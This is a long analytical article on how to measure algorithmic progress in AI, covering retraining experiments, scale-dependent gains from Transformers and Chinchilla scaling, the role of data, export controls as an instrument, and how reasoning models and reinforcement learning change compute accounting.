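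Model families can't show how an old recipe would have done with modern amounts of compute, so someone has to retrain it to find out. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares a modern Transformer with an LSTM and with a "Retro" Transformer that uses older choices for four components. The team varied each model's size while tuning the learning rate, so neither the release date nor a company's spending decision affects the comparison.

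Retraining one component at a time isn't enough, because improvements overlap. In the same experiments, multiplying the separate gains would have predicted almost three times the combined gain the team measured. A crossed design avoids this by training every combination of old and new components. With two model recipes and two datasets, for example, four runs show the effect of each change and whether one works better with the other. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* crosses recipes, from GPT-2's to that of the open model OLMo-2, with datasets from the 9 billion tokens of OpenWebText (2019) to the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb (2025). The article calls it a naive reading that most progress from 2019 to 2024 was simply better data engineering.

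The main limitation is small scale. The Transformers in the LSTM comparison had at most 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation to frontier compute covers about five orders of magnitude. Old recipes are also hard to tune, and a poorly tuned one makes progress look faster than it was. The team found it almost impossible to scale a Transformer trained with SGD, an older optimiser, at batch sizes above 128, and found little published work on scaling LSTMs.

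Retraining a new recipe with little compute has the opposite problem, because developers had little reason to make their methods work well at small scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that they may have developed methods suited to large runs because they were increasing compute. A modern frontier recipe may therefore do worse on a small compute budget than a recipe researchers could have designed for that budget. A fair test would include a recipe designed for each scale.

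### Assigning compute at random

In most companies, the recipe that does best in small trials gets the most compute. A developer could break this link by shortlisting several recipes and randomly choosing which to scale up and how far. Recipe quality and compute would then be unrelated on average, even if nobody could measure quality. The developer would have to use some of its compute on recipes it expects to be worse, so the design is unattractive for the largest runs but practical for medium-sized ones.

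*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) proposes assigning compute budgets to researchers at random and measuring how much each group improves its methods. This addresses a different question, whether b itself depends on compute. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups, the experiment would need about 63 researchers in each. Groups would have to keep their discoveries from each other until the end, because sharing them would shrink the measured difference. The paper also points out that testing whether an innovation works at the frontier takes a frontier-sized training run, which few organisations can afford.

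### Outside shocks and why they may fail

If nobody can assign compute, an analyst can look for an event that changed it for unrelated reasons. Economists call such an event an instrument. It has to meet two conditions. Relevance means that it really changed the amount of compute, and exclusion means that it affected capability only through compute. The estimate is then

k = change in capability caused by the event / change in ln F caused by the event

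Suppose that a delayed power connection halves a developer's training compute, which lowers ln F by 0.69, and that its next model scores 0.12 units lower than it otherwise would have. Then k is 0.12/0.69 = 0.17. If the developer used the delay to improve its recipe by 0.05 units, the model would score only 0.07 units lower, and the estimate would drop to 0.10. If having fewer chips for experiments left its recipe 0.05 units worse, the estimate would rise to 0.25. The developer might also divert chips from other work to the training run, so that the delay hardly changed F.

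Instrumental-variable studies may have little data. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) addresses a related question, how easily AI companies can replace researchers with compute. It uses local wages as an instrument for the ratio of wages to compute prices, and has 27 observations. By a common rule of thumb, the F-statistic for the instrument's relevance should exceed 10. It is 125 in one version of the analysis and 9.9 in the other.

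Export controls on chips are a more obvious candidate. In October 2022, the United States tightened its controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. This affected only some developers, so an analyst could compare them with the rest before and after the change. A broader framework, published in January 2025, is much less useful because, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the US administration rescinded it that May, before its main obligations took effect.

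The 2022 US export controls may not meet either condition. DeepSeek still trained its V3 model on Nvidia chips, so the controls reduced compute by less than the rules suggest. Their timing also wasn't independent of AI progress. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* reports that US officials had been following scaling laws and acted because they saw compute as essential to AI. Officials may have intervened when they expected Chinese models to improve quickly, which would hide part of the controls' effect.

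Analysts also disagree about whether the controls changed recipes. Critics argue that scarcity forced Chinese companies to become more efficient. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) rejects this, noting that American companies also constantly improve efficiency within fixed budgets. If the critics are right, b rose because of the controls, and k would come out too low.

A shortage of chips could also slow the discovery of better methods. In the discussion under *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, one commenter argued that algorithmic progress comes from spending compute on experiments and would stop if compute did. Another replied that researchers mostly find new methods in small runs. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) supports the reply. It examines how many past innovations researchers could still have developed under various compute caps, and concludes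 that neither caps alone nor export controls alone are likely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, including in rival states. If so, this threat to exclusion is modest, but the effect of scarcity on efficiency remains unresolved.

The controls hit all Chinese developers at about the same time, so they are closer to one event than to dozens of independent ones. Construction delays at individual sites would provide more separate events that are less politically driven, but companies rarely disclose which training run a delay affected.

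### Testing every model on the same questions

Better tests reduce the errors in C and make its uncertainty measurable, but they can't separate the effects of compute from those of training recipes. Ho, Denain and colleagues had to use average scores because many benchmarks have no public results for individual questions. With those results, an analyst can remove questions that leaked into training data, give each question equal weight however the benchmarks are divided, and calculate a standard error for each model's score. If a model gets half the questions right on a 100-question test, its score has a standard error of 5 percentage points.

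Evaluators should test all models with the same prompts, tools and limits on reasoning. This includes retesting old models, because scores from their release dates reflect the methods of that time. Closed developers sometimes withdraw old versions, so evaluators need to test them while they are still available. Using a well-chosen subset of questions keeps the cost down.

### A specification for a joint study

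The dataset needs one row for each model and a linked table with one row for each answer to a test question.

| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Identity | Exact version, developer, base model and model family |
| Dates | End of training, if known, and release |
| Size and data | Total and active parameters; tokens processed and distinct tokens |
| Training compute | Pre-training and post-training separately, each with a range and the method of estimation |
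| Borrowed compute | Whether the developer used distillation or synthetic data, and the teacher's compute |
| Test conditions | Evaluator, date, prompt, tools and number of reasoning tokens |
| Answers | Question, result and any known leak |
| Reason for inclusion | Record, popularity, membership of a family, or random choice |

Models without compute figures should stay in the table, with the field marked as missing, so that other analysts can see who is absent.

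The statistical model has four parts:

recorded ln F = true ln F + error

C = k_f × ln(F/10²⁴) + b_f + u

b_f = b₀ + gt + ε_f

k_f = k₀ + k₁t + κ_f

The subscript f stands for a model family, t is now the number of years since a fixed start date, and g is the yearly rise in b. The term u covers differences between individual models. The spread of the compute error is known from the recorded range, so the fit can correct for that error. Each family has its own return to compute, k_f, which varies around an average (through κ_f) and may change over time (through k₁). Compute is measured relative to 10²⁴ FLOP because, when k varies, the value of b depends on the reference amount chosen.

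The fitting program must allow ε_f, the part of recipe quality that the date doesn't explain, to be correlated with the family's compute. Many standard programs fit the model as if the two were uncorrelated. Differences between families would then influence the estimate of k, and Whitfill's bias would return. At a given F, yearly progress from recipes is g + k₁ ln(F/10²⁴), so the study should report it at several scales, such as 10²², 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP. The interval for k₁ will be wide because few families are available today, but setting k₁ to zero would hide that uncertainty.

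Before using real data, the analyst should generate artificial data with known values of k and g, add realistic errors and selection, and check that the program recovers them. The analyst should then repeat the real analysis with these changes:

- **Compute:** replace each uncertain figure with its low and high values, and leave out figures derived from benchmark scores.
- **Missing models:** give closed models a range of plausible compute figures instead of dropping them.
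- **Frontier:** compare record-setting models, the models with the most compute, and a sample chosen without regard to results.
- **Distillation:** exclude distilled models, then include them with the teacher's compute added.
- **Dependence:** leave out one developer at a time, and treat models with the same base as a group when calculating intervals.
- **Selection:** report how large s would have to be to halve the estimated rate of progress.

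Publishing the code also matters, because it lets others find errors and check how much they affect the results. Whitfill found a bug in the code for the 2024 study, but it changed the numbers little.

Finally, the analyst should register predictions before the relevant models are tested. The most useful predictions are those that differ between rival estimates. Suppose a developer announces a new family whose largest model has 100 times the training compute of its smallest. The largest should score about 13 ECI points higher if k is 0.12, and about 22 points higher if k is 0.20. If measurement errors are as large as they are for GPT-4 and LLaMA-7B, one family wouldn't be enough to distinguish the two values, but an average over four would separate them by about three standard errors. The registration should name the families, the questions, the rule for estimating compute and the result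 that would lead to rejecting each value of k.

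## Whether the gains from better methods grow with compute

Most estimates of algorithmic progress assume that a better method reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. If the reduction grows with scale instead, some of the progress that analysts credit to new methods came from running existing methods with more compute.

### Constant and growing savings

Suppose reducible loss under an old recipe follows a power law:

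reducible loss = A₀/F^α₀

A new recipe follows the same law with A₁ and α₁. To match an old model trained with F operations, a developer using the new recipe needs a smaller amount, F′. Setting the two losses equal gives

saving = F/F′ = (A₀/A₁)^(1/α₁) × F^(1 − α₀/α₁)

If the two exponents are equal, the last factor is 1 and the saving is the same at every scale. If the new recipe has the larger exponent, the saving grows with F.

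Hans Gundlach and colleagues measured such curves for a modern Transformer and an LSTM in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The Transformer had an exponent of 0.093 and an A of 86.2, while the LSTM had an exponent of 0.067 and an A of 39.7. At these values, the Transformer's compute saving grows 1.9-fold for every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute.

| Compute used by the LSTM | Saving if the exponents were equal | Saving from the fitted curves |
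|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ FLOP | 7× | 7× |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 7× | 26× |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 7× | 94× |
| 10²² FLOP | 7× | 340× |

This is a problem for the equation C = k ln F + b. If capability is minus the logarithm of reducible loss, k is the exponent and b is −ln A. Switching from the LSTM to the Transformer raises k by 0.026 but lowers b by 0.78, so an analyst who looked only at b would conclude that the Transformer was worse. The two lines cross near 10¹³ FLOP. Above that, the Transformer leads by 0.026 ln F − 0.78, so giving the lead as a single number requires choosing a value of F.

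The credit for progress then depends on the order in which an analyst counts the changes. Take the step from an LSTM trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP to a Transformer trained with 10²² FLOP, using the same fitted curves:

| Order of the changes | Credit to compute | Credit to the recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Compute first | 63% | 37% |
| Recipe first | 88% | 12% |

About a quarter of the gain exists only because both compute and methods changed. Shapley values would split that quarter evenly, giving compute 75% of the total gain, but the even split is a convention.

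### Testing one component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues began with the many small changes that developers have made to the Transformer. They took a model with 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component at a time for an alternative, and compared the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach.

| Change | Compute saved |
|---|---|
| Normalising the signal before each block instead of after it | 1.87× |
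| AdamW optimiser instead of SGD | 1.67× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word positions | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU activation function | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm | 1.09× |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Under 1.05× |

These savings overlap, so multiplying them overstates the total. Multiplying the relevant ones predicts that the modern Transformer needs 3.55 times less compute than the "Retro" version with its four older components, but the measured figure was 1.33. Including the step from LSTM to Transformer raises the predicted figure to 21.7 and the measured one to 7.9. This is probably because components of the same generation work well together, so a single old component reduces efficiency more in a modern model than it did alongside others of its generation.

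The team then included rough estimates from other studies: a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better tokenisers. This brought the total gain to 76-fold. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated a gain of about 22,000-fold for roughly the same period, which is about 290 times as large.

### Extrapolating to larger models

To look for the missing factor, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text. The Retro Transformer's exponent was 0.089, close to the modern version's 0.093, so the four newer components save nearly the same factor of compute at every scale tested. But the modern Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9 to 29 times as the team lowered the loss target.

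Chinchilla's rebalancing of model size and training text is the other change whose benefit grows with compute. Kaplan and colleagues' rule makes models too large, and increasingly so as compute grows. The team calculated the effect of this error from Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, without new training runs, and extrapolated the benefits of both changes to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, its compute budget for 2023.

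| Change | Compute saved | Share of the gain, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Other changes | 2.6× | 12% |
| All together | 3,360× | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes therefore account for 88% of the gain. The total gain from 2012 to 2023 works out at about 2.1-fold a year and is still 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate. The team suggests that data selection, tokenisers, untested innovations or errors in the exponents could explain the difference. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had credited the Transformer with a gain of only about 7 times, or 20% of the total.

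For a developer with only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total improvement could be as little as 20-fold, which is less than the 32-fold hardware gain that Moore's law would bring in ten years.

The Chinchilla figure needs correcting because it uses the original constants, including the rounded β that Besiroglu and colleagues criticised. With their replacement values, the saving at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP is about 2.4 instead of 3.7, which lowers the total to roughly 2,100. The compute budget is also modest for 2023 because it follows the trend for all notable models. GPT-4 used about 1,600 times more compute, so the largest models would have saved more if the curves hold that far.

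### Progress relative to which method?

Suppose developers train models with one modern mixture-of-experts recipe, using more compute each year but never improving the recipe. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its compute saving relative to an LSTM would grow by 63% a year. The saving relative to an ordinary Transformer, which uses all its parameters on every token, would stay at a factor of 2. Both figures are correct, so a published rate of progress needs a stated reference method and amount of compute. A fast rate relative to an old method doesn't mean that recipes are still improving.

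Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026), uses this argument to dismiss the earlier estimate as mostly an artefact. If Transformers beat LSTMs by a factor of N at 2018 scale and 10N at 2025 scale, an analyst could record a further tenfold improvement in algorithms over those seven years even though nobody had changed the algorithm.

A commenter replied that the 2024 study fitted a formula to models with many different dates and amounts of compute, rather than just comparing each new model with an LSTM, so it should have found no progress if later models were no better at equal compute. That would be right if compute varied widely at each date, but compute and date rise together in those data. Because the formula also keeps the exponents fixed, a steeper slope could easily show up in the fit as progress over time.

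However, neither the switch from LSTMs to the Transformer nor the adoption of Chinchilla's rule can explain the faster rates found in recent data. Estimates of 6-fold or 16-fold a year are based mostly on models released since 2023, after developers had made both changes.

Recent models also show no clear trend in the gains as compute increases. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate that, at fixed training compute, capability rose by 1.6 units a year at about 10²³ FLOP, 0.1 to 0.5 between about 3 × 10²³ and 4 × 10²⁴, and 1.2 at about 4 × 10²⁶. Without the first figure, the gains would seem to grow with compute. Each figure comes from three to ten models, too few to settle the question.

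### How far to trust the curves

In Epoch AI's review of the evidence, Anson Ho objects that the Transformer runs ended near 10¹⁸ FLOP and the LSTM runs below 10¹⁷, far below the frontier compute to which Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated. Extrapolating that far greatly magnifies small errors in the exponents. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total compute saving ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the saving in every case, so their large share is better supported than the total.

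The study also compared few architectures. The team did check that a two-layer LSTM performed worse than the one-layer version, and the study's Transformer exponent agrees with Porian and colleagues' results. But all the models read only 128 tokens at a time, so the experiments could miss the value of methods designed for long texts.

Mixture-of-experts models may be another scale-dependent improvement. Gundlach's team assumed that they save a constant factor of 2, but *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) found that the saving grows with compute. It predicted a factor of more than 7 at 10²² FLOP for a model that activates 3.1% of its parameters. If the saving does grow, even progress measured against ordinary Transformers would continue as compute grew, and the scale-dependent share would exceed 88%.

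The largest omission is data. The team ran no experiments on training sets, because loss depends on the text used to measure it and is therefore a poor way to compare them. It took its threefold figure from other work. It also left out post-training altogether.

### The case for better data

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that data explains most of what analysts call algorithmic progress. Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training set-up as Llama 2 but performs far better. Millidge attributes this to a larger training set that matches the tested skills much more closely, with large amounts of synthetic maths, code and exam-style questions, whereas Llama 2's data was mostly ordinary web pages. Millidge offers little quantitative evidence but proposes testing the claim by training old and new recipes on old and new data with the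 same compute.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han ran a test of this kind, a crossed experiment with budgets of 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple choice. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, improvements in data from 2019 to 2025 reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and improvements in model recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

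The two savings multiply to 44-fold, but the joint improvement was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Patel and Han describe the gains as mostly independent because the sum of a data effect and a recipe effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. The gap between 15-fold and 44-fold suggests that the gains overlap when measured in compute.

Gains from data methods can also shrink or reverse as compute grows. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, applied five filters to a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. Each filter kept between 2% and 50% of the sample. Filtering helped small models, but once models had at least 330 million parameters and had trained long enough, the unfiltered sample gave a lower loss than any filtered version. Filtering discards information, and large models can learn from poor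 text without being made worse by it. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) found a similar reversal in models trained on images and captions, where the strictest filter was best in short runs and worst in long ones.

Mohri and colleagues varied the sample size and extrapolated to the full archive of 240 trillion tokens. They predict that training on unfiltered data could become the best choice once compute reaches about 10³⁰ FLOP, roughly 2,000 times the compute of Grok 4. Filtering should therefore still help at today's scale, but by less than small experiments suggest. Patel and Han expect the same of their own result. They add that many changes to model recipes mattered because they made very large runs possible, a benefit that small experiments can't measure. Neither study covers data that developers create, such as expert-written answers.

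Scale-dependent architecture is the better explanation for the older estimate of 22,000, which is based on loss on standard texts. Training on exam-style questions would do little to improve that loss. Estimates from recent benchmark scores would capture the gains from such training in full, so data is the better explanation for those.

### Byrnes's accounting

Byrnes separates improvements to the core learning method from better data, support for longer texts and faster use of the hardware. Byrnes estimates that core improvements since 2018, excluding the Transformer and Chinchilla's rule, have raised compute efficiency by less than a factor of 10, or about 30% a year. Within that total, Byrnes allows a factor of up to 3 for mixture-of-experts models, under 1.5 for the changes that Gundlach's team examined and 2 for everything the team didn't examine.

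As a check, Byrnes considers nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it costs $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes splits the 600-fold fall in cost as follows:

| Source | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× |
| Better learning methods | 5× |
| Faster use of the hardware | 2.5× |
| Better data | 8× |

Of Byrnes's factors, only the learning methods and the data reduce the number of operations. Together they give a 40-fold reduction over seven years, or 1.7-fold a year, close to the 1.57-fold that Patel and Han measured. But Byrnes chose the factors to show that the total was plausible, so the agreement is weak support.

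One commenter listed more than a dozen methods in recent Chinese models that nobody had tested in this way, including the Muon optimiser, which the commenter credits with a factor of about 2. A member of Gundlach's team agreed that several newer methods matter but said they fall outside the study period of 2012 to 2023. The accounting is therefore weakest for the latest models.

### If compute stopped growing

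When compute stops growing, the saving from a scale-dependent method that developers already use stops growing too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates this with an extreme model:

capability = min(A, F) × F

A is the quality of the algorithms, and capability here is on a multiplicative scale. While A is below F, doubling A doubles capability. Once A exceeds F, capability stays at F² until someone adds compute, however much the algorithms improve. Real progress is unlikely to stop so abruptly. The same paper suggests that developers with a fixed budget could look for methods that use it better.

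Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates the size of the effect from an earlier version of Gundlach's figures. Algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 7 months with growing compute, but only about every 13 months with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and almost all of that slower gain came from the switch to Transformers. If compute stopped growing, researchers could also overlook new discoveries, since a method that helps only in large runs looks unremarkable in small ones.

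Forethought also gives a reason progress after a halt might be faster than this history suggests. Each new level of compute may make different methods useful, and many of these could still be undiscovered if compute stopped growing at a very high level. Data may also keep improving. Ho notes that capabilities rose in the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale-dependent methods.

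These differences matter for proposals to cap the size of training runs. Forethought cites a proposal for a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, which assumes the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, a run at the cap after five years would match one using 243 times as much compute with the original methods. At Patel and Han's rate of 1.57-fold a year, it would match one using about 10 times as much, although that rate leaves out post-training and everything developers keep secret.

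## Reasoning models and the compute that training totals miss

A cap on training runs would not limit the compute a model uses after training, and that compute has mattered much more since 2024. Reasoning models write out a long chain of steps before they answer. Developers use reinforcement learning to teach them to do this, mostly on maths and programming problems that a computer can mark. OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

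Recording only pre-training compute leaves out the compute used for reinforcement learning and for inference, which is running the trained model to produce answers. A reasoning model also has no single benchmark score, because it usually scores higher when the user lets it think for longer.

DeepSeek's V3 and its reasoning model R1 share a base model. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, V3 has an ECI of 133.1 and R1 has 139.7. According to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, R1's reinforcement learning took about 20% as much compute as V3's pre-training. At the average k from the Llama families (4.0 ECI points per unit of ln F), 20% more compute should add 0.7 points. R1 scored 6.6 points higher than V3, about the gain expected from five times the pre-training compute. The true gain may be larger, since DeepSeek trained V3 partly on the outputs of an earlier version of R1.

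### Testing for an acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted curves to early results on four measures and checked how well each curve predicted later results. The measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of several maths benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a programming benchmark that gives models five attempts and no outside tools.

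The eight candidate curves were a straight line, separate lines for reasoning and other models, a line with at most one bend, and five curves that steepen at different rates. The steepest was a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. The researchers fitted each curve to the earliest models, measured its error over the next six months, added the next data point and repeated the test.

Separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best overall predictions on the ECI, the time horizon and the maths index. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several of the steepening curves predicted nearly as well, so the data show an acceleration but not its exact shape. Four ways of selecting the data led to the same broad conclusions.

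WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. Developers may not have aimed their reinforcement learning at tasks with such tight limits. The index also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

The jump is also visible in the September 2026 ECI data, in which the trend line for reasoning models rises by 14 points a year and the line for other models rises by 6. On the day o1-mini came out, the reasoning line was already 4.7 points higher, equal to about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

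Epoch AI's later tests are better evidence on whether progress accelerated than an earlier analysis by Ho and colleagues, who looked for a change of slope in their own capability scores. Their program placed the change in April 2024, when the rate rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. That 1.95-fold increase is just under the doubling they required before calling it an acceleration. When they ran the program on simulated data with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period covered. A positive result would therefore raise the odds of a real acceleration only 2.6-fold (1/0.38), even if the program never missed one.

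The estimated bend in April 2024 comes five months before the first reasoning models, but this doesn't mean it had a different cause. If the two parts of the fitted line have to meet, a sudden jump in September pulls the estimated bend earlier. Epoch AI's two trend lines, extended backwards, cross in early February 2024.

### Possible causes

Faster growth in pre-training compute is an unlikely cause. To add 8 ECI points a year, developers would have had to multiply the yearly growth factor by 7.4, for example from 5 to 37. Public estimates show no increase close to that size, least of all for the best-scoring models.

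Other possible causes are better training methods, more inference compute, and benchmarks that suit reinforcement learning. They are hard to separate because, as Epoch AI points out, developers began using more reinforcement learning and more inference compute within the same few months. The three measures that accelerated consist largely of maths and programming, where computers can easily check answers and developers have concentrated their efforts. Progress may have sped up less on work that is harder to check.

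Results on individual benchmarks provide some evidence of this. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compared reasoning models with similar models that lacked reasoning training. The reasoning models showed essentially no gain on about 10% of benchmarks and gained more than 5 percentage points on most of the others. They had little advantage at writing fiction or working out where a photograph was taken. The choice of benchmarks therefore affects the size of the acceleration, but the gains are too widespread for that choice to explain all of it.

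### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, has an ECI of 137.6. GPT-5 followed in August with 150.0, although it very likely took less compute to train. If so, b in the equation C = k ln F + b rose by more than 12.4 points in under six months, which is equivalent to multiplying training compute by at least 22.

GPT-4.5's results are consistent with pre-training still working. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, the blogger tmychow estimated the return to compute from Meta's eight Llama 3 models and found that GPT-4.5 did at least as well as expected for a model with ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute. This fits the ECI data, in which GPT-4.5 scores 11.4 points more than the original GPT-4 and a tenfold increase in compute is worth about 9.2. That leaves only about 2 points for two years of better training recipes, which is surprisingly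 little, but GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points.

Epoch AI attributes OpenAI's decision to the higher return on post-training. Until 2024, most developers used about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. With the new reasoning methods, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute and cost far less. As an illustration, Epoch AI suggests that a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training could match one with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of the older post-training.

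OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5. But experiments on a larger model take more time and compute, and OpenAI probably didn't have the data for a much longer post-training run. OpenAI also faced pressure from competitors. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI probably considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. GPT-5's smaller size may also have made it cheaper to run, though Epoch AI is unsure how much this influenced the decision.

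Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training compute was growing too fast to remain a small part of the total. GPT-6 Astra had the highest ECI score in September 2026, but GPT-5 shows that a higher score doesn't prove a model used more compute.

The evidence on other 2026 models is mostly indirect. The guess of 10²⁷ FLOP for Claude Mythos is a single total that doesn't separate pre-training from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimates how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and inference, but these figures describe whole companies. It also extends past trends to project that about 30 notable models will have passed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027.

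### How much reasoning training is worth

Researchers at Epoch AI expressed the gain from reasoning as a compute-equivalent gain. They fitted an S-curve of score against pre-training compute for OpenAI's GPT models, then used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. They assumed that OpenAI had built o1 from GPT-4o. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times the compute it had used. A similar comparison of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a central estimate of 10 times, with results ranging from 1 to 100 times.

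A tenfold gain is probably too high for capability in general, because the estimates come from maths and science tests. The 4.7-point jump in the ECI trend corresponds to about 3 times more compute, and the step from V3 to R1 corresponds to about 5 times more. Newer GPT models had better pre-training methods as well as more compute, so the fitted curve may be too steep, which would make the estimated gain too low. The pairing of models is also partly guesswork.

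On a logarithmic scale, Epoch AI credits about half of Claude's gain to training and half to longer thinking. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, uses the same data but attributes most of the gain to longer thinking. They disagree partly over what counts as training. Even without its extended thinking mode, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times more tokens than its predecessor, and Epoch AI's method counts the benefit of those extra tokens as a gain from training.

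Neither split is complete, because the two effects depend on each other. Reinforcement learning teaches a model to use a long chain of steps well, so some of the benefit appears only when the model has both that training and enough time to work through the steps.

### How reinforcement learning scales

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of chip time to study the returns to reinforcement learning. They fitted an S-curve with a ceiling:

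score = s₀ + (A − s₀)/(1 + (R_mid/R)^B)

Here s₀ is the score before reinforcement learning, R is the compute used for it, and A is the score the model would reach with unlimited R. R_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve.

The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run and correctly predicted the results up to 100,000. The test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so this was easier than predicting scores on a new benchmark.

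The ceiling, A, depends on the training recipe. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Some methods that looked best in short runs fell behind in longer ones. A change that raises the ceiling has no fixed compute-equivalent gain, because no amount of extra reinforcement learning with the old recipe would lift performance above the old ceiling.

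Most runs stop too early to show where the ceiling is. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that this S-curve and a straight line in the logarithm of compute both fit almost perfectly. It also reports that predictions were reliable up to about twice the compute in maths, but varied more in coding and planning. Developers were increasing this compute tenfold in about four months in early 2025, so a doubling covered only about five weeks of growth.

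The return to reinforcement learning also depends on pre-training. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, tested this with chess models, which are cheap enough to train many times. They pre-trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles for four of the model sizes. Their results fit

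score = f(pre-training loss) + g × log₁₀(R/R_ref)

where R_ref is a fixed reference amount of compute. Models with lower pre-training loss scored higher at the same R. The slope g was steeper for models that had trained on more games, so they also gained more from each tenfold increase in R.

The best share of compute to use for reinforcement learning rose with the budget, from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. The same dependence on pre-training appeared in a language model with 1 billion parameters trained mostly on maths text. These models are much smaller than frontier models, so the direction of the effect is more informative than the percentages.

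### Exchange rates between kinds of compute

Ord estimated that it takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute. On OpenAI's charts for o1, 100 times more inference compute raised the score on a maths competition from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

Earlier studies found that using 1,000 times more inference compute has about the same effect as using 100 times more training compute. Combining the two gives the rates below. The ECI figures assume a pre-training k of 0.168.

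| Kind of compute | Increase worth one hundredfold rise in pre-training | ECI points per tenfold increase | Extra yearly growth needed for 8 more points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 100× | 9.2 | 7.4× |
| Inference | 1,000× | 6.1 | 20× |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,000,000× | 3.1 | 400× |

These rates allow a rough comparison of the causes of the acceleration. Extended thinking made Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers 10 to 20 times longer, which is enough to explain the initial jump in the ECI. To explain the faster rate since then, compute per answer would have to grow 20-fold every year.

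Inference compute still contributes to recent records. Of the 13 reasoning models that set an ECI record up to June 2026, five were OpenAI's "pro" versions, which use more compute for each answer. The pro version led the standard one by 0.5 points for o3 and 3.0 points for GPT-5.5. Each score is uncertain by two or three points, so this is only weak evidence that the lead has grown.

Reinforcement learning could at first have accounted for all of the acceleration. If its compute grows tenfold every four months, it grows 1,000-fold a year, which would add about 9 points. Growth that fast was possible only because developers started with so little reinforcement learning compute. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase makes the whole training run 5.5 times larger. Ord thought xAI had reached this point with Grok 4 in July 2025, and that the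 reinforcement learning gains that took little extra compute were nearly over.

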